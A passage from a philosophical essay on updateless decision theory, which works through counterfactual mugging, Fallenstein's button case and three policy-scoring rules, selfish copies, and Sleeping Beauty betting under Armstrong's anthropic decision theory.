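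A reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening their eyes, to going left. On this view, UDT gives the right advice and the selfish person has merely failed to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed that a selfish person would want to commit, but said that one who never had could still call going right rational given their values. He wasn't sure how to answer such a person without showing that those values were somehow wrong. The reader then agreed that going right would be rational for such a person.

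This is a substantial concession from Dai, who invented UDT. It leaves his theory intact for agents without indexical values, and he sees no reason to build an AI that has them. But humans plausibly do have such values, and hardly any of us have bound ourselves. Whether an agent even wants to be bound depends on the timing and on its decision theory. After the predictor has made her prediction, an EDT agent that hasn't looked would still want to be bound to go left, because being bound would be evidence that the left box has no bomb. A CDT agent that is sure it isn't the simulation would not, because binding itself now can't remove a bomb that is already there.

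*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people can bind themselves by a mental act, much like the general resolution in Stastny's first motivation. In the essay's example, someone who has made this resolution sees the bomb and, after an hour of tears and pacing, takes the left box because they couldn't live with betraying their past self. The essay grants that whether anyone could really do this is an empirical question.

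The agent here acts out of loyalty to an earlier self who did exist, not out of concern for counterfactual selves. Schwarz similarly suggests dealing with blackmail by giving a CDT agent enough pride that it would rather suffer than submit. In Bomb, the agent would have to value its loyalty more than its life.

### Who gains when the agent goes left

As with the transparent boxes, the agent's policy makes some selves more likely without making them richer, since anyone who sees an empty left box takes it for free, whatever they would have done on seeing a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) relies on this difference in likelihood when it points out that people who would go left even with a bomb there virtually never see one. Someone who cares only about how well their counterfactual selves fare therefore has no reason to take the left box and burn.

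Some proponents of going left say instead that you must be the one unlucky version in a trillion trillion, and that by going left you spare all the others the cost of the right box. This distinguishes the versions by whether the predictor erred rather than by what they see. On that count the others do gain, since each of them would see a bomb and pay if your policy were to go right. But the choice then looks like burning one person to save a vast number of others $100 each. Many people who would run a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning for their own convenience would refuse to burn someone else to save others money, although the arithmetic is the same.

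The concern weight, w, also behaves strangely in this case, because its effect depends on which outcome is given zero utility. The table above gives zero to living and paying nothing. On that scale, only people who see a bomb lose anything, so discounting the other branch changes nothing and an agent with w = 0 still goes left. Now suppose that death has zero utility instead and life is worth $10 million. If the agent would go right, the branch with the bomb is nearly certain and contributes $9,999,900. If it would go left, that branch contributes nothing, and the branch without a bomb is nearly certain and contributes w × $10 million. The agent goes left only if w is above 0.99999.

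With w = 1, the choice of zero on the utility scale makes no difference, because adding the same amount to every outcome raises the value of both policies equally. With w below 1, the same addition gives a larger increase to the policy that makes the agent's actual situation more likely. An agent that discounts its other selves therefore has to decide whether seeing the bomb and surviving is better or worse than there being no such observer, a question that does not arise in the coin games.

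The reader who debated with Dai suggested that a selfish person who sees the bomb could adopt UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw a bomb and had made no commitment. The reader expected such an agent to go right. It does if the function ranks a copy surviving the encounter above no such copy existing, but if the function counts only losses, the agent goes left. Dai saw nothing wrong with the suggestion, but thought the person would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might hesitate for a long time before making that change.

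## A choice that affects whether the chooser exists

In Bomb, the choice of an agent that gives no weight to excluded branches depends on which outcome it counts as zero. Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, met the same difficulty in 2014 while examining a proposal that updating means no longer caring about worlds where nobody is making one's observations. Dai raised partial concern in response to the same proposal. Fallenstein turned the proposal into a formula for calculating what an agent without concern for excluded worlds would do, and rejected it because of a case in which the agent's choice affects whether it exists to make that choice.

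### A coin tossed before anyone was born

Suppose Omega tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. It now asks you for $100. If it had turned the sky green, it would have paid out $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 under a blue sky.

In 2010, Fallenstein thought you should keep the money. In Nesov's version, a person who expects a visit from Omega has a reason, before the toss, to become someone who pays. Nobody ever has that reason in the blue-sky mugging, because everyone has always seen a blue sky and so has always known enough to conclude that paying brings no benefit.

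By 2014 Fallenstein had changed position, partly because of an argument about minds that nothing ever runs. A computation might produce a conscious person if a brain or a computer carried it out. Fallenstein calls that person an l-zombie, short for "logical zombie", if nothing ever does. If the coin had landed the other way, you, with your memories of a blue sky, would be an l-zombie. Omega could still have forecast your choice without simulating you, much as people can guess from someone's old forum posts what they would do in a new situation.

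A real person who thinks "I am conscious, so I must exist" is right, but an l-zombie's computation contains the same inference and reaches a false conclusion. Normally this does no harm because nothing in the real world depends on it. In the mugging, however, Omega pays nothing under a green sky if the blue-sky version of you would reason that it exists and can therefore keep its $100. Nobody can arrange for only the real versions to reason this way, so Fallenstein concludes that you should pay.

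The argument explains how someone who doesn't exist could affect a payment, but it doesn't show that the payment should matter to you, because the $10,000 is lost only under a green sky and you can see that the sky is blue. Fallenstein thinks you should believe what the evidence supports, act as updateless reasoning recommends, and feel sad about the result, because the real person is the only one who feels anything.

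One reader questioned the claim that people under a blue sky never had a reason to commit themselves. They know the sky is blue, but they may not know what that implies. Until Omega explains the deal, blue could be the colour that brings $10,000 or the colour that costs $100. If they think the two equally likely, a general resolution to pay is worth making, even if they have seen the sky all their lives.

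*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) fills a similar gap in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes up, or how many copies of her do. In the incubator variant, nobody exists before the toss, so no earlier Beauty can make decisions for the people created after it. The paper adopts the principle that adding an initial Beauty, whom the experimenters then copy, doesn't change the problem. By the same principle, we could add someone who existed before Omega's toss and would have wanted you to pay. But the principle assumes that this imaginary predecessor's wishes should count, and a person who refuses to pay will ask why they should.

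### The button

Fallenstein's other reason for changing sides was a case in which updating seems to lead to a plainly bad choice. You wake up in 2100. Omega explains that it kidnapped you in 2014 and kept you in suspension, and it gives you a box with a button that carries a penalty if you press it. The penalty was horrific in the original version, but after a reader objected, Fallenstein agreed that losing one dollar would have made the point just as well.

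Omega adds that either humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. In any other case, Omega would have woken you at the same time but given you no button. If humanity has died out, you will have no chance to restart it.

Humanity's fate is already settled, and the button is not connected to it. You would lose something by pressing the button and gain nothing, so Fallenstein thinks you clearly should not press it.

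Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000 units of utility, its extinction is worth 0, and pressing reduces utility by 1. Survival and extinction are equally likely, and Omega's forecasts are wrong 1 per cent of the time, which gives four possible worlds.

| World | Prior probability | If you would press | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, forecast right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
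| Humanity survived, forecast wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, forecast right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, forecast wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

In every row, refusing is at least as good as pressing, and in two rows it is better by 1.

### Three ways to score a policy

Fallenstein scored the two policies with a simplified form of UDT, which *SUDT* (2014) sets out. A decision problem consists of possible worlds with prior probabilities, the situations in which the agent might have to decide, and the actions open to it in each. Whoever states the problem also specifies what every policy leads to in every world and how good that outcome is. The agent therefore needs nothing like Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. If P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the utility of following policy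 π in that world, the updateless score is

S(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

with the sum running over all the worlds, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest score.

Fallenstein's preferred version of counterfactual mugging shows how demanding this rule can be. Omega tosses a coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. You must choose whether Omega creates a benevolent, very powerful AI or destroys the world. On tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction on heads, and destroyed the world if it predicted that you would choose the AI. The policy of choosing destruction on heads saves humanity with a probability of 0.999, so the rule recommends it even to someone who knows that the coin landed heads.

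Fallenstein remarks that it is hard to see from the formula why anyone would object, because it doesn't represent which situations a conscious person actually experiences. To state the rival rules, Fallenstein added a function m(w, π). In the simple cases here, it equals 1 if following policy π in world w means that someone makes the observation in question, and 0 otherwise. For the button, m is 1 wherever the table has "Button" and 0 elsewhere.

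An agent that uses naive updating keeps only the worlds where m is 1 and renormalises:

N(π) = Σ P(w) × m(w, π) × U(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) × m(w, π).

The pseudo-Bayesian rule leaves the prior probabilities as they are, but gives zero utility to any world in which nobody makes the observation:

B(π) = Σ P(w) × m(w, π) × U(w, π).

This is the formula for having no concern at all for excluded worlds, and it corresponds to a concern weight of zero.

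If you would press, you see a button in the first and last rows of the table. An agent that updates naively gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the last 0.01, so pressing scores 0.99 × 999 − 0.01 × 1 = 989. If you would refuse, you see a button in the middle two rows. Humanity has survived in only one of them, which has a probability of 0.01 after updating, so refusing scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The pseudo-Bayesian scores use the same rows with their original probabilities.

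| Rule | Press | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Simple updateless theory | 499.5 | 500 |
| Naive updating | 989 | 10 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian rule | 494.5 | 5 |

An agent following either of the last two rules presses the button, and by a wide margin. The naive updater would press even if it lost 979 units by doing so, almost as much as humanity's survival is worth. With the original loss of 1 unit, it presses as long as Omega's forecasts are wrong less than 49.95 per cent of the time, so the problem doesn't require a very accurate predictor.

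The naive updater presses because it sees pressing as excellent news about humanity. The pseudo-Bayesian agent knows that it can't affect whether humanity survives. It presses because it can affect which world contains a version of itself with a button, and it cares only about that world.

### When updating and indifference agree

The two formulas differ only in the sum below the division sign, which is the prior probability that someone makes the observation if the agent follows policy π. Call it Z(π). Then

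N(π) = B(π) ÷ Z(π).

If the policy does not affect whether anyone makes the observation in any world, Z is the same for every policy. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so an agent that has stopped believing in excluded worlds and an agent that has stopped caring about them always make the same choices.

Counterfactual mugging is a case of this kind. Omega asks for money only on tails, whatever you would do, so Z is one half for both policies. Paying has a pseudo-Bayesian score of −$50 and an updated score of −$100, while refusing scores zero on both, so both favor refusing. An observer therefore can't tell whether someone who keeps the $100 has stopped believing in the heads world or stopped caring about it. A forum member discussing UDT had made this point informally years earlier. They thought they might as well have updated, since they didn't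 care about worlds that conflicted with what they had already seen.

With Christiano's transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what it sees, which is why an agent with a concern weight of zero left the small box when it saw that the other was full, while the updating agent took both. In the button case, the choice affects which worlds contain a button, but the total probability of seeing one is one half either way, because survival and extinction are equally likely. The two rules therefore agree again, and reinterpreting updating as indifference does not improve the choices it recommends.

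### Good news about humanity

One reader thought pressing the button was right, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Other readers' replies included the simple test of asking what policy you would commit to before any of this began. Committing to take one box leads the predictor to put the million there, but committing to press the button does nothing for humanity. It changes only the circumstances in which Omega gives you the button, and makes things worse when it does.

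Suppose the story runs 10,000 times with people who would press the button and 10,000 times with people who would refuse. Humanity survives in about 5,000 runs of each group. Among the people who would press, about 4,950 receive a button in a world where humanity survived and 50 in a world where it didn't. Among those who would refuse, the figures are reversed. Among people with buttons, those who press seem to live in much better worlds, but that is because of how Omega hands out the buttons. If we count cases in Newcomb's problem the same way, more of the people who take one box really do get the million.

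The reader had a point about EDT. In the button case, ordinary EDT amounts to naive updating. An agent who takes one box only because doing so is good news about the box's contents should therefore press the button too, unless the agent is already certain that it won't press it.

A CDT agent sees the button, updates and refuses. Let q be the probability it then gives to humanity's survival. Since pressing doesn't cause humanity to survive or die out, q is the same for both actions. Pressing is worth 1,000q − 1 and refusing is worth 1,000q. Like the naive updater, this agent has completely discarded the excluded worlds, and it has no concern for anyone in them, yet it gets the right answer. Updating alone is therefore not enough to produce the naive updater's mistake, which seems to come from combining the update with treating one's own action as evidence.

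Soares and Fallenstein later argued against EDT with a case that has the same either/or structure, called Evidential Blackmail. An AI that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the message but doesn't say which situation is the real one.

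An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't undo a scandal. Before any message arrives, the policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and the policy of refusing has an expected loss of $0.6 million. A well-known defence of EDT is that an agent with enough self-knowledge won't act just to receive good news. Soares and Fallenstein present this case as one where that defence doesn't apply.

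Another reader asked whether the button differs in principle from the Smoking Lesion, an older objection to EDT. In the Smoking Lesion, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. *Coherent Care* treats this as a defective test, because people who know they follow CDT expect to smoke whether or not they have the condition, so the statistics can't be true of them. The button case doesn't have this defect, because Omega can forecast either kind of agent, and either kind can end up holding a button when everything Omega told it is true.

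Besides the two failed rules, Fallenstein considered one repair that keeps some updating, but found it ad hoc. Knowing of no rule better than these three, Fallenstein concluded for the time being that trying to update in problems like these was hopeless. CDT's success with the button suggests that this is too strong a conclusion about updating in general. But CDT treats every forecast as fixed, so it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wants to take one box and leave the button alone needs another repair. FDT does both because, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, an FDT agent, like one following Dai's procedure, doesn't condition on its observation.

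Under Fallenstein's ad hoc repair, the agent rules out a world only if none of the agent's available policies would lead to the observation there. In the button case, each of the four worlds contains a button under one policy or the other, so the agent rules out none of them and refuses to press. In counterfactual mugging, no policy leads Omega to ask for money when the coin lands heads, so the agent rules out heads and keeps its $100. The repair looks attractive to someone who finds both answers right.

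Fallenstein objected that the result could depend on which actions we list, since adding an option that the agent would never take could change its choice between the other two. Suppose Omega would accept a song instead of the $100, and on heads would also make its request, falsely reporting tails, to anyone it predicts would sing. The agent doesn't want to sing, but because singing would lead to the request on heads, it can no longer rule heads out, so it now pays the $100.

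### Where zero lies

Unlike naive updating, the pseudo-Bayesian rule also has the problem with zero that arose in Bomb. If we add k to every utility, the updateless score and the updated score both rise by k for every policy. The pseudo-Bayesian score rises by k × Z(π), which favours policies that make the observation more likely if k is positive and less likely if k is negative.

Evidential Blackmail shows the effect. We can measure utility by the AI's losses or, if it starts with $1,000 million, by the money it has left. These scales differ only by a constant. The probability that the AI receives the message is 0.996 if it would pay and 0.004 if it would refuse. The scores, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

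| Rule | Losses: pay | Losses: refuse | Money left: pay | Money left: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple updateless theory | −100.2 | −0.6 | 899.8 | 999.4 |
| Naive updating | −100 | −150 | 900 | 850 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian rule | −99.6 | −0.6 | 896.4 | 3.4 |

The updateless agent refuses to pay whether it counts losses or money, and the naive updater pays either way. The pseudo-Bayesian agent refuses if it counts losses, because it then treats a world without the message as though nothing had been lost there. It pays if it counts money, because it then treats such a world as though the AI had gone bankrupt.

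Fallenstein illustrated the problem with an agent whose choice determines whether it exists. Omega creates the agent only if Omega predicts that the agent will press a certain button. A pseudo-Bayesian agent presses the button if the resulting world has a utility above zero, so it needs to know how good not existing is. Fallenstein could get such a number from some intuitions about what to want, but not from any intuition about updating. If the pseudo-Bayesian rule only expresses belief revision in terms of utility, it is odd that the rule requires a number that belief revision never uses.

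In the original button case, Z is one half for both policies, so moving the scale's zero point adds the same amount to both scores. Choosing a better scale therefore can't fix the pseudo-Bayesian rule in that case.

### Could someone really want this?

The remaining defence is that the rule describes what some people want. A reader of *SUDT* described such preferences using the coin that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads. An agent could care whether its own future is good or bad, but not whether futures are good or bad in worlds it doesn't inhabit. When the coin lands heads, this agent chooses the benevolent AI. The reader anticipated the objection that this choice condemns many versions of the agent in other worlds, and replied on the agent's behalf that those versions "still aren't me".

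Fallenstein answered that a decision theory should not tell an agent what to value. An agent with these preferences can follow simple updateless theory and will choose the AI. But Fallenstein did not share them, and still cared about the real world when imagining being an l-zombie whose choices affected it.

Pressing the button requires much stranger preferences. In the worlds that the pseudo-Bayesian agent ignores, you still exist. Omega wakes you in the same year, after the same life, and the first difference is that it doesn't give you a button. Fallenstein thought that an agent would have to be extraordinarily selfish not to care about someone who was exactly like it until five seconds ago.

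Even selfishness doesn't quite describe the agent that presses the button, since a person who cares only about avoiding the cost of pressing won't press. The agent gives up something of its own because it attaches enormous value to humanity's survival, but only in worlds where it has a button in front of it. People may well care less about strangers in worlds that never came about, but it is hard to believe that anyone's concern for humanity depends on whether they have a button.

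Caring a little less about those worlds, as Dai suggested one might, is hardly better than not caring about them at all. If the agent gives them weight w, pressing scores 494.5 + 5w and refusing scores 5 + 495w, so the agent presses unless w is above about 0.999. But if the agent discounts only its own interests in excluded worlds and counts humanity's interests fully in every world, it refuses, because humanity contributes 500 to both scores and pressing only adds a penalty.

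A person could also care only about what happens in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be. *Coherent Care* allows for this in an unfinished proposal, where facts such as how Omega's coin landed can form part of an agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what it should care about. The proposal groups possible worlds by those facts. A policy is acceptable if no alternative does at least as well in every group and better in at least one.

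In counterfactual mugging, paying does better on heads and refusing does better on tails, so an agent may do either. It may keep its $100 because it wants utility in the real world. In the button case, refusing does better both in the group of worlds where humanity survived (1,000 against 999.01 for pressing) and in the group where it died out (0 against −0.01). Refusing is also never worse in any of the four worlds considered individually. An agent that cares only about the actual world can therefore refuse to pay Omega and also not press the button. The agent that presses cares only about whichever world has it holding a button, and its choice affects which world that is.

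## Copies who both exist: selfishness and the narrowing of concern

Someone who refuses to give Omega $100 after tails may be indifferent to the heads self because that self is a different person, or because it doesn't exist. A case in which both selves exist removes the second reason. Dai described one in the comments on his *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). He was replying to a reader who doubted that counterfactual mugging had a right answer and asked whether there was any other objection to an agent that cares only about what it will perceive.

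Suppose an egoist is about to be copied and expects to become either copy with equal probability. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist values the first option at 0.5 units and the second at 1, so it hopes the chooser will be generous. After the copying, a chooser who is still an egoist takes the one unit, because the second option gives it nothing. The egoist therefore has a reason, before the copying, to become some other kind of agent.

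This is the same conflict as in counterfactual mugging, but here the two units go to someone who will actually enjoy them. A chooser gives the copy the two units if it values the copy's pleasure more than half as much as its own. Ordinary altruism is enough for this, so the chooser needs no opinion about branches that didn't happen.

In Dai's case, only one copy chooses and it gets nothing back for its generosity, so correlation between the copies can't replace altruism as a reason to be generous. If both copies faced the same choice, they would be playing Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent that expects its twin to choose as it does cooperates for its own sake.

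### What the bell changes

Christiano's two copies face the same conflict. They care about each other until each learns from a bell which one it is. Christiano sees little way to escape the inconsistency between the original person and the later copies.

He also gives a version with money, in which two copies, A and B, each have a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. While neither copy knows its letter, even a selfish EDT agent presses. It expects the other copy to do the same, so pressing gives it an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2, which is worth 50 cents on average. A selfish CDT agent doesn't press, because its own button can only cost it $1 or do nothing. Once A has seen its letter, it knows pressing will cost it $1, so it presses only if it cares about B at least half as much as itself.

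Seeing the letter rules out no possible world. Both copies already knew that A and B existed and what each button did, so they learn only which of two real people they are. When Omega's coin lands tails, the agent also learns that its other self never existed. The selfish agent's choice changes in both cases, so some refusals to pay Omega may come from ordinary selfishness rather than from a view about whether excluded branches matter. An altruist who counts everyone's dollars equally presses A's button both before and after seeing the letter, but may still refuse to pay Omega.

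### Three designs for a selfish agent

In the post itself, Dai asks how selfishness could work in a decision-making agent, and describes three designs.

The first has a utility function that depends on its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which considers every program that could be producing its observations and tries to maximise the reward it will perceive. The second is a UDT agent with a fixed utility function over histories of the world. Its designer makes it selfish by including a detailed description of the agent in that function. The third also has preferences about the world, but they change. It begins by caring about everyone, then after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

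Dai says the first and third designs refuse the counterfactual mugger. The third refuses because its heads self has not seen tails, so the $10,000 for that self no longer counts. It also keeps the one unit of pleasure for itself, because it and its copy have had different experiences by then. The pseudo-Bayesian rule ignores only worlds in which nobody makes the agent's observation, but the third design also ignores people in the actual world who haven't made it.

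The first design is harder to analyse. One reader proposed a simplified AIXI that starts with two possible environments, one for each result of the toss. When it learns that the toss came up tails, it gives the heads environment a probability of zero and keeps the money. Others doubted that this shows what the full AIXI would do, because the full AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, none of which can contain it.

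An agent with the second design can pay Omega. If the designer wrote the description before the toss, both possible selves fit it, and the agent cares about both. The agent also gives two units to a copy made later, because that copy fits the description too, but it can still be indifferent to strangers. An agent can therefore be selfish in the usual sense, favouring one individual over others, and still pay Omega.

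Dai thinks humans can't have started with the second design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. One reader replied that a goal can point to a person without describing them, much as a stored file position refers to data on whichever computer holds it. This explains how a brain could represent selfish goals, but it doesn't make them stable under copying. If someone duplicates the computer, each stored position refers to data on its own machine. Likewise, each copy of a selfish person would care about itself.

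Another reader thought Dai was using "selfish" to mean "not updateless". Dai answered that he meant the ordinary sense, that people care more about themselves than about others, and was proposing that they do so because they are not updateless. On that proposal, people are selfish because their observations have narrowed a concern that was once wider. This is an odd account of infants, who don't seem to begin by caring about everyone, though Dai offered the third design only as a concrete example. A different reader wondered whether people have selfish values at all, or just assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own.

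### Freezing, rewinding or continuing to change

An AI of the third design judges its values by the values it has now. Dai expects it to turn itself into the second design, with a fixed copy of its current values, so that later observations can't narrow them further. A human might also decide that the earlier narrowing was a mistake, in which case the remedy would be to restore the values from before it.

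The difference matters if the narrowing has already happened. Suppose someone copies an agent of the third design on Monday, and Omega's coin lands tails on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the agent decides what to do about its values, then has to answer Omega and choose whether to be generous to its copy.

| What it does about its values | Pays for Tuesday's toss | Gives its copy two units | Pays after a later toss lands tails | Favours itself over strangers |
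|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets them keep changing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Freezes them on Wednesday | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewinds them to Sunday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewinds them to before its first observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row follows from where the third design starts. Dai notes that an agent that rewinds all the way is no longer selfish, but rewinding only to Sunday is hard to justify. If the agent does so because an observation shouldn't change what it cares about, the same reason applies to everything it observed before Sunday. Freezing avoids this problem, but leaves the agent permanently indifferent to anyone it happened to have stopped caring about by Wednesday.

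Dai adds a third possibility, which is to keep the "irrational" decision theory, perhaps because one values a way of deciding that isn't too alien. He concludes only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

DiGiovanni offers a stronger defence of letting one's values change. He appeals to Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at different times as separate decision-makers, just as two different people are. On this view, a conflict between Sunday's self and Wednesday's is no more irrational than a conflict between two people. But Sunday's self can foresee that one copy will take one unit when the other copy could have had two, and would still like to prevent this.

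When Dai raised the question again in the discussion of Christiano's bell, Christiano favoured something close to freezing. He would want to resolve to keep caring about both copies after learning which one he was, but he saw no particular reason to undo earlier changes. He thought ordinary moral and decision-theoretic arguments were strong enough to restore a good deal of altruism between copies anyway.

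### What UDT leaves out

In 2023, Dai listed seven problems that work on UDT had exposed, and put selfishness first. He wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT "solves" this (his quotation marks) by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. It does so by defining utility over histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". Dai added that humans "seemingly do have indexical values", and asked what to do about that. He didn't present UDT as the answer, and said he was no longer sure it was even on the right track.

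One reader asked whether non-indexical values are just as unstable in an agent that updates. They are, at least in Omega's game. Before the toss, someone who would give all the money to a hospital wants to commit to paying. But if they update after the coin lands tails, they see only that the hospital would lose $100. To pay Omega, they also have to stop updating. In Dai's copying case, however, impartial values are enough, because an altruist gives the two units whether or not they update, and even if they follow CDT.

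Another contributor compared the disagreement between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which people prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, but switch to the smaller one when it is near. This contributor thought rational agents should settle both kinds of disagreement by internal negotiation. That seems right for copies that can still offer each other something. But the chooser in Dai's case has nothing to gain from a bargain by the time it chooses, so the negotiation would have to happen before the copying.

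### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

How much an agent cares about its copies can also affect what looks like a dispute about probability. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, that is her only awakening. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Halfers hold that she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. Thirders say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

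Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids choosing between them. He asks what Beauty should pay for a ticket worth £1 on tails when she can buy one each time she wakes. As in UDT, the calculation uses the coin's original chances. On tails she makes the same choice twice, because she can't tell the awakenings apart.

Let x be the price in pounds. If Beauty adds up what she gains and loses over all her awakenings, the expected value of buying is

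½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay anything up to 2/3. If she takes the average over awakenings instead, it is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

so she should pay up to 1/2. At a price of 60p, the first Beauty expects to gain 10p and the second to lose 10p. They agree about every fact and every probability, but the first bets as a thirder would and the second as a halfer would.

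*Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes the underlying idea as "You're all your copies at once." Beauty can act as though there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. That leaves open whether a gain to two copies is worth twice as much as a gain to one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether, for a hedonist, doubling the number of identical copies doubles the value of the pleasure they feel. Giving every copy full weight conflicts with the intuition that we needn't care much about dying so long as identical copies of us live on.

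Averaging has an odd result too, because the answer depends on who else is in the average. If Beauty also cares about n other people whom the bet doesn't affect, the highest price she will pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 when n is zero, about 0.65 when n is 10, and close to 2/3 when n is large. Armstrong compares this to a familiar complaint about one method of assigning anthropic probabilities, that its answer depends on which group of observers you count yourself among.

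### Two kinds of selfish Beauty

Copies can be identical and still want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Selfish copies share the goal "everything to me" but disagree about who should get the money.

He finds selfishness harder to define than altruism, and distinguishes two versions of it. One copy is called Sleeping Beauty and the other Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each, and on tails both do. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty values only herself. A psychologically selfish one also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she values whichever of the two exists. The table gives the value of buying the ticket to Sleeping Beauty.

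| World | Probability | Adds up | Averages | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she should pay | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Neither of the two selfish women cares about a copy who is awake at the same time as her. They differ only over a world in which Snow White exists and Sleeping Beauty doesn't. The psychologically selfish one counts Snow White's loss there as her own, and this concern for someone who might have existed in her place lowers her price from 2/3 to 1/2. An observer can infer very little from a price of 2/3, because a Beauty who cares fully about her copies and one who doesn't care about them at all would both pay it.

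The results for selfish copies are also less secure than the others. A Beauty who cares about all her awakenings can commit to a price on Sunday, but selfish copies don't share each other's goals, so that commitment doesn't carry over to them. Armstrong therefore needs a further principle, that agents should make the same decision in any two problems that offer the same linked choices with the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle. He also suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because selfish agents who could redefine it would have a reason to.

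Results like these raise a question from Dai's 2023 list: if different approaches to anthropic probability are really different preferences, where do those preferences come from? Few people have a view on whether to add or average over their copies until someone describes a bet to them.

### Hearing "you are in Room 1"

Dai tested Armstrong's account of selfishness by asking what happens when a copy finds out where she is. In this version, if the coin lands heads, a machine creates one Beauty in Room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two Beauties, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Someone tells a selfish Beauty that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads.

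Before hearing her room number, she can consider the plan of buying the ticket if she turns out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certainly there, so she gains 1 − x. On tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so she loses x/2 on average. The plan is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x/2) = ½ − 3x/4,

and she should accept any price below 2/3. After hearing "Room 1", she values the tails world entirely by what happens to the woman in Room 1, who loses the full x. Buying is now worth ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 1/2. At 60 cents, the plan was worth 5 cents to her before she heard the number, and carrying it out now has a value of −10 cents.

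Armstrong's explanation was that the news changes her utility as well as her information. "Room 1" is evidence for heads, because it was certain on heads and only 50 per cent likely on tails. A halfer who updated would raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and would pay up to 2/3 if only her own money were at stake. But the news also makes her stop caring about the woman in Room 2, so the woman in Room 1 goes from half of her concern in the tails world to all of it. This doubles the weight of the possible loss, which exactly cancels the effect of the evidence.

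Dai thought the rule behind this was wrong, and gave an everyday counterexample. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them the true result and one the opposite. You hear "heads". You would presumably pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But a selfish agent who averages over everyone who might be "me", meaning everyone who heard "heads", would pay only up to 50 cents. At a price of x dollars, the average is a gain of 1 − x if the coin landed heads and a loss of x if it landed tails, however many people heard "heads". Dai pointed out that such an agent would never learn anything in a universe so large that somebody makes every possible observation.

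Armstrong first replied that an agent averaging over all 100 people would pay 99 cents, which is true but isn't what a selfish agent would do under the rule. He then suggested that an agent who counts only the people who heard "heads" must also account for how much more likely a person is to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding up over the people who heard "heads" would also restore the price of 99 cents, since 99 people hear it on heads and one hears it on tails. Counting people this way has the same effect as updating, so an agent that updates first and then adds up uses the same evidence twice.

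Christiano noticed this while thinking about EDT. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50 per cent chance of being true and checks it on a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. The calculator shows "true". The agent lives in a very large universe, where N copies of it are checking the same statement on similar calculators. The agent is impartial, so it cares about the total won by all the copies, and it expects every copy that sees "true" to choose as it does. Someone offers it a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

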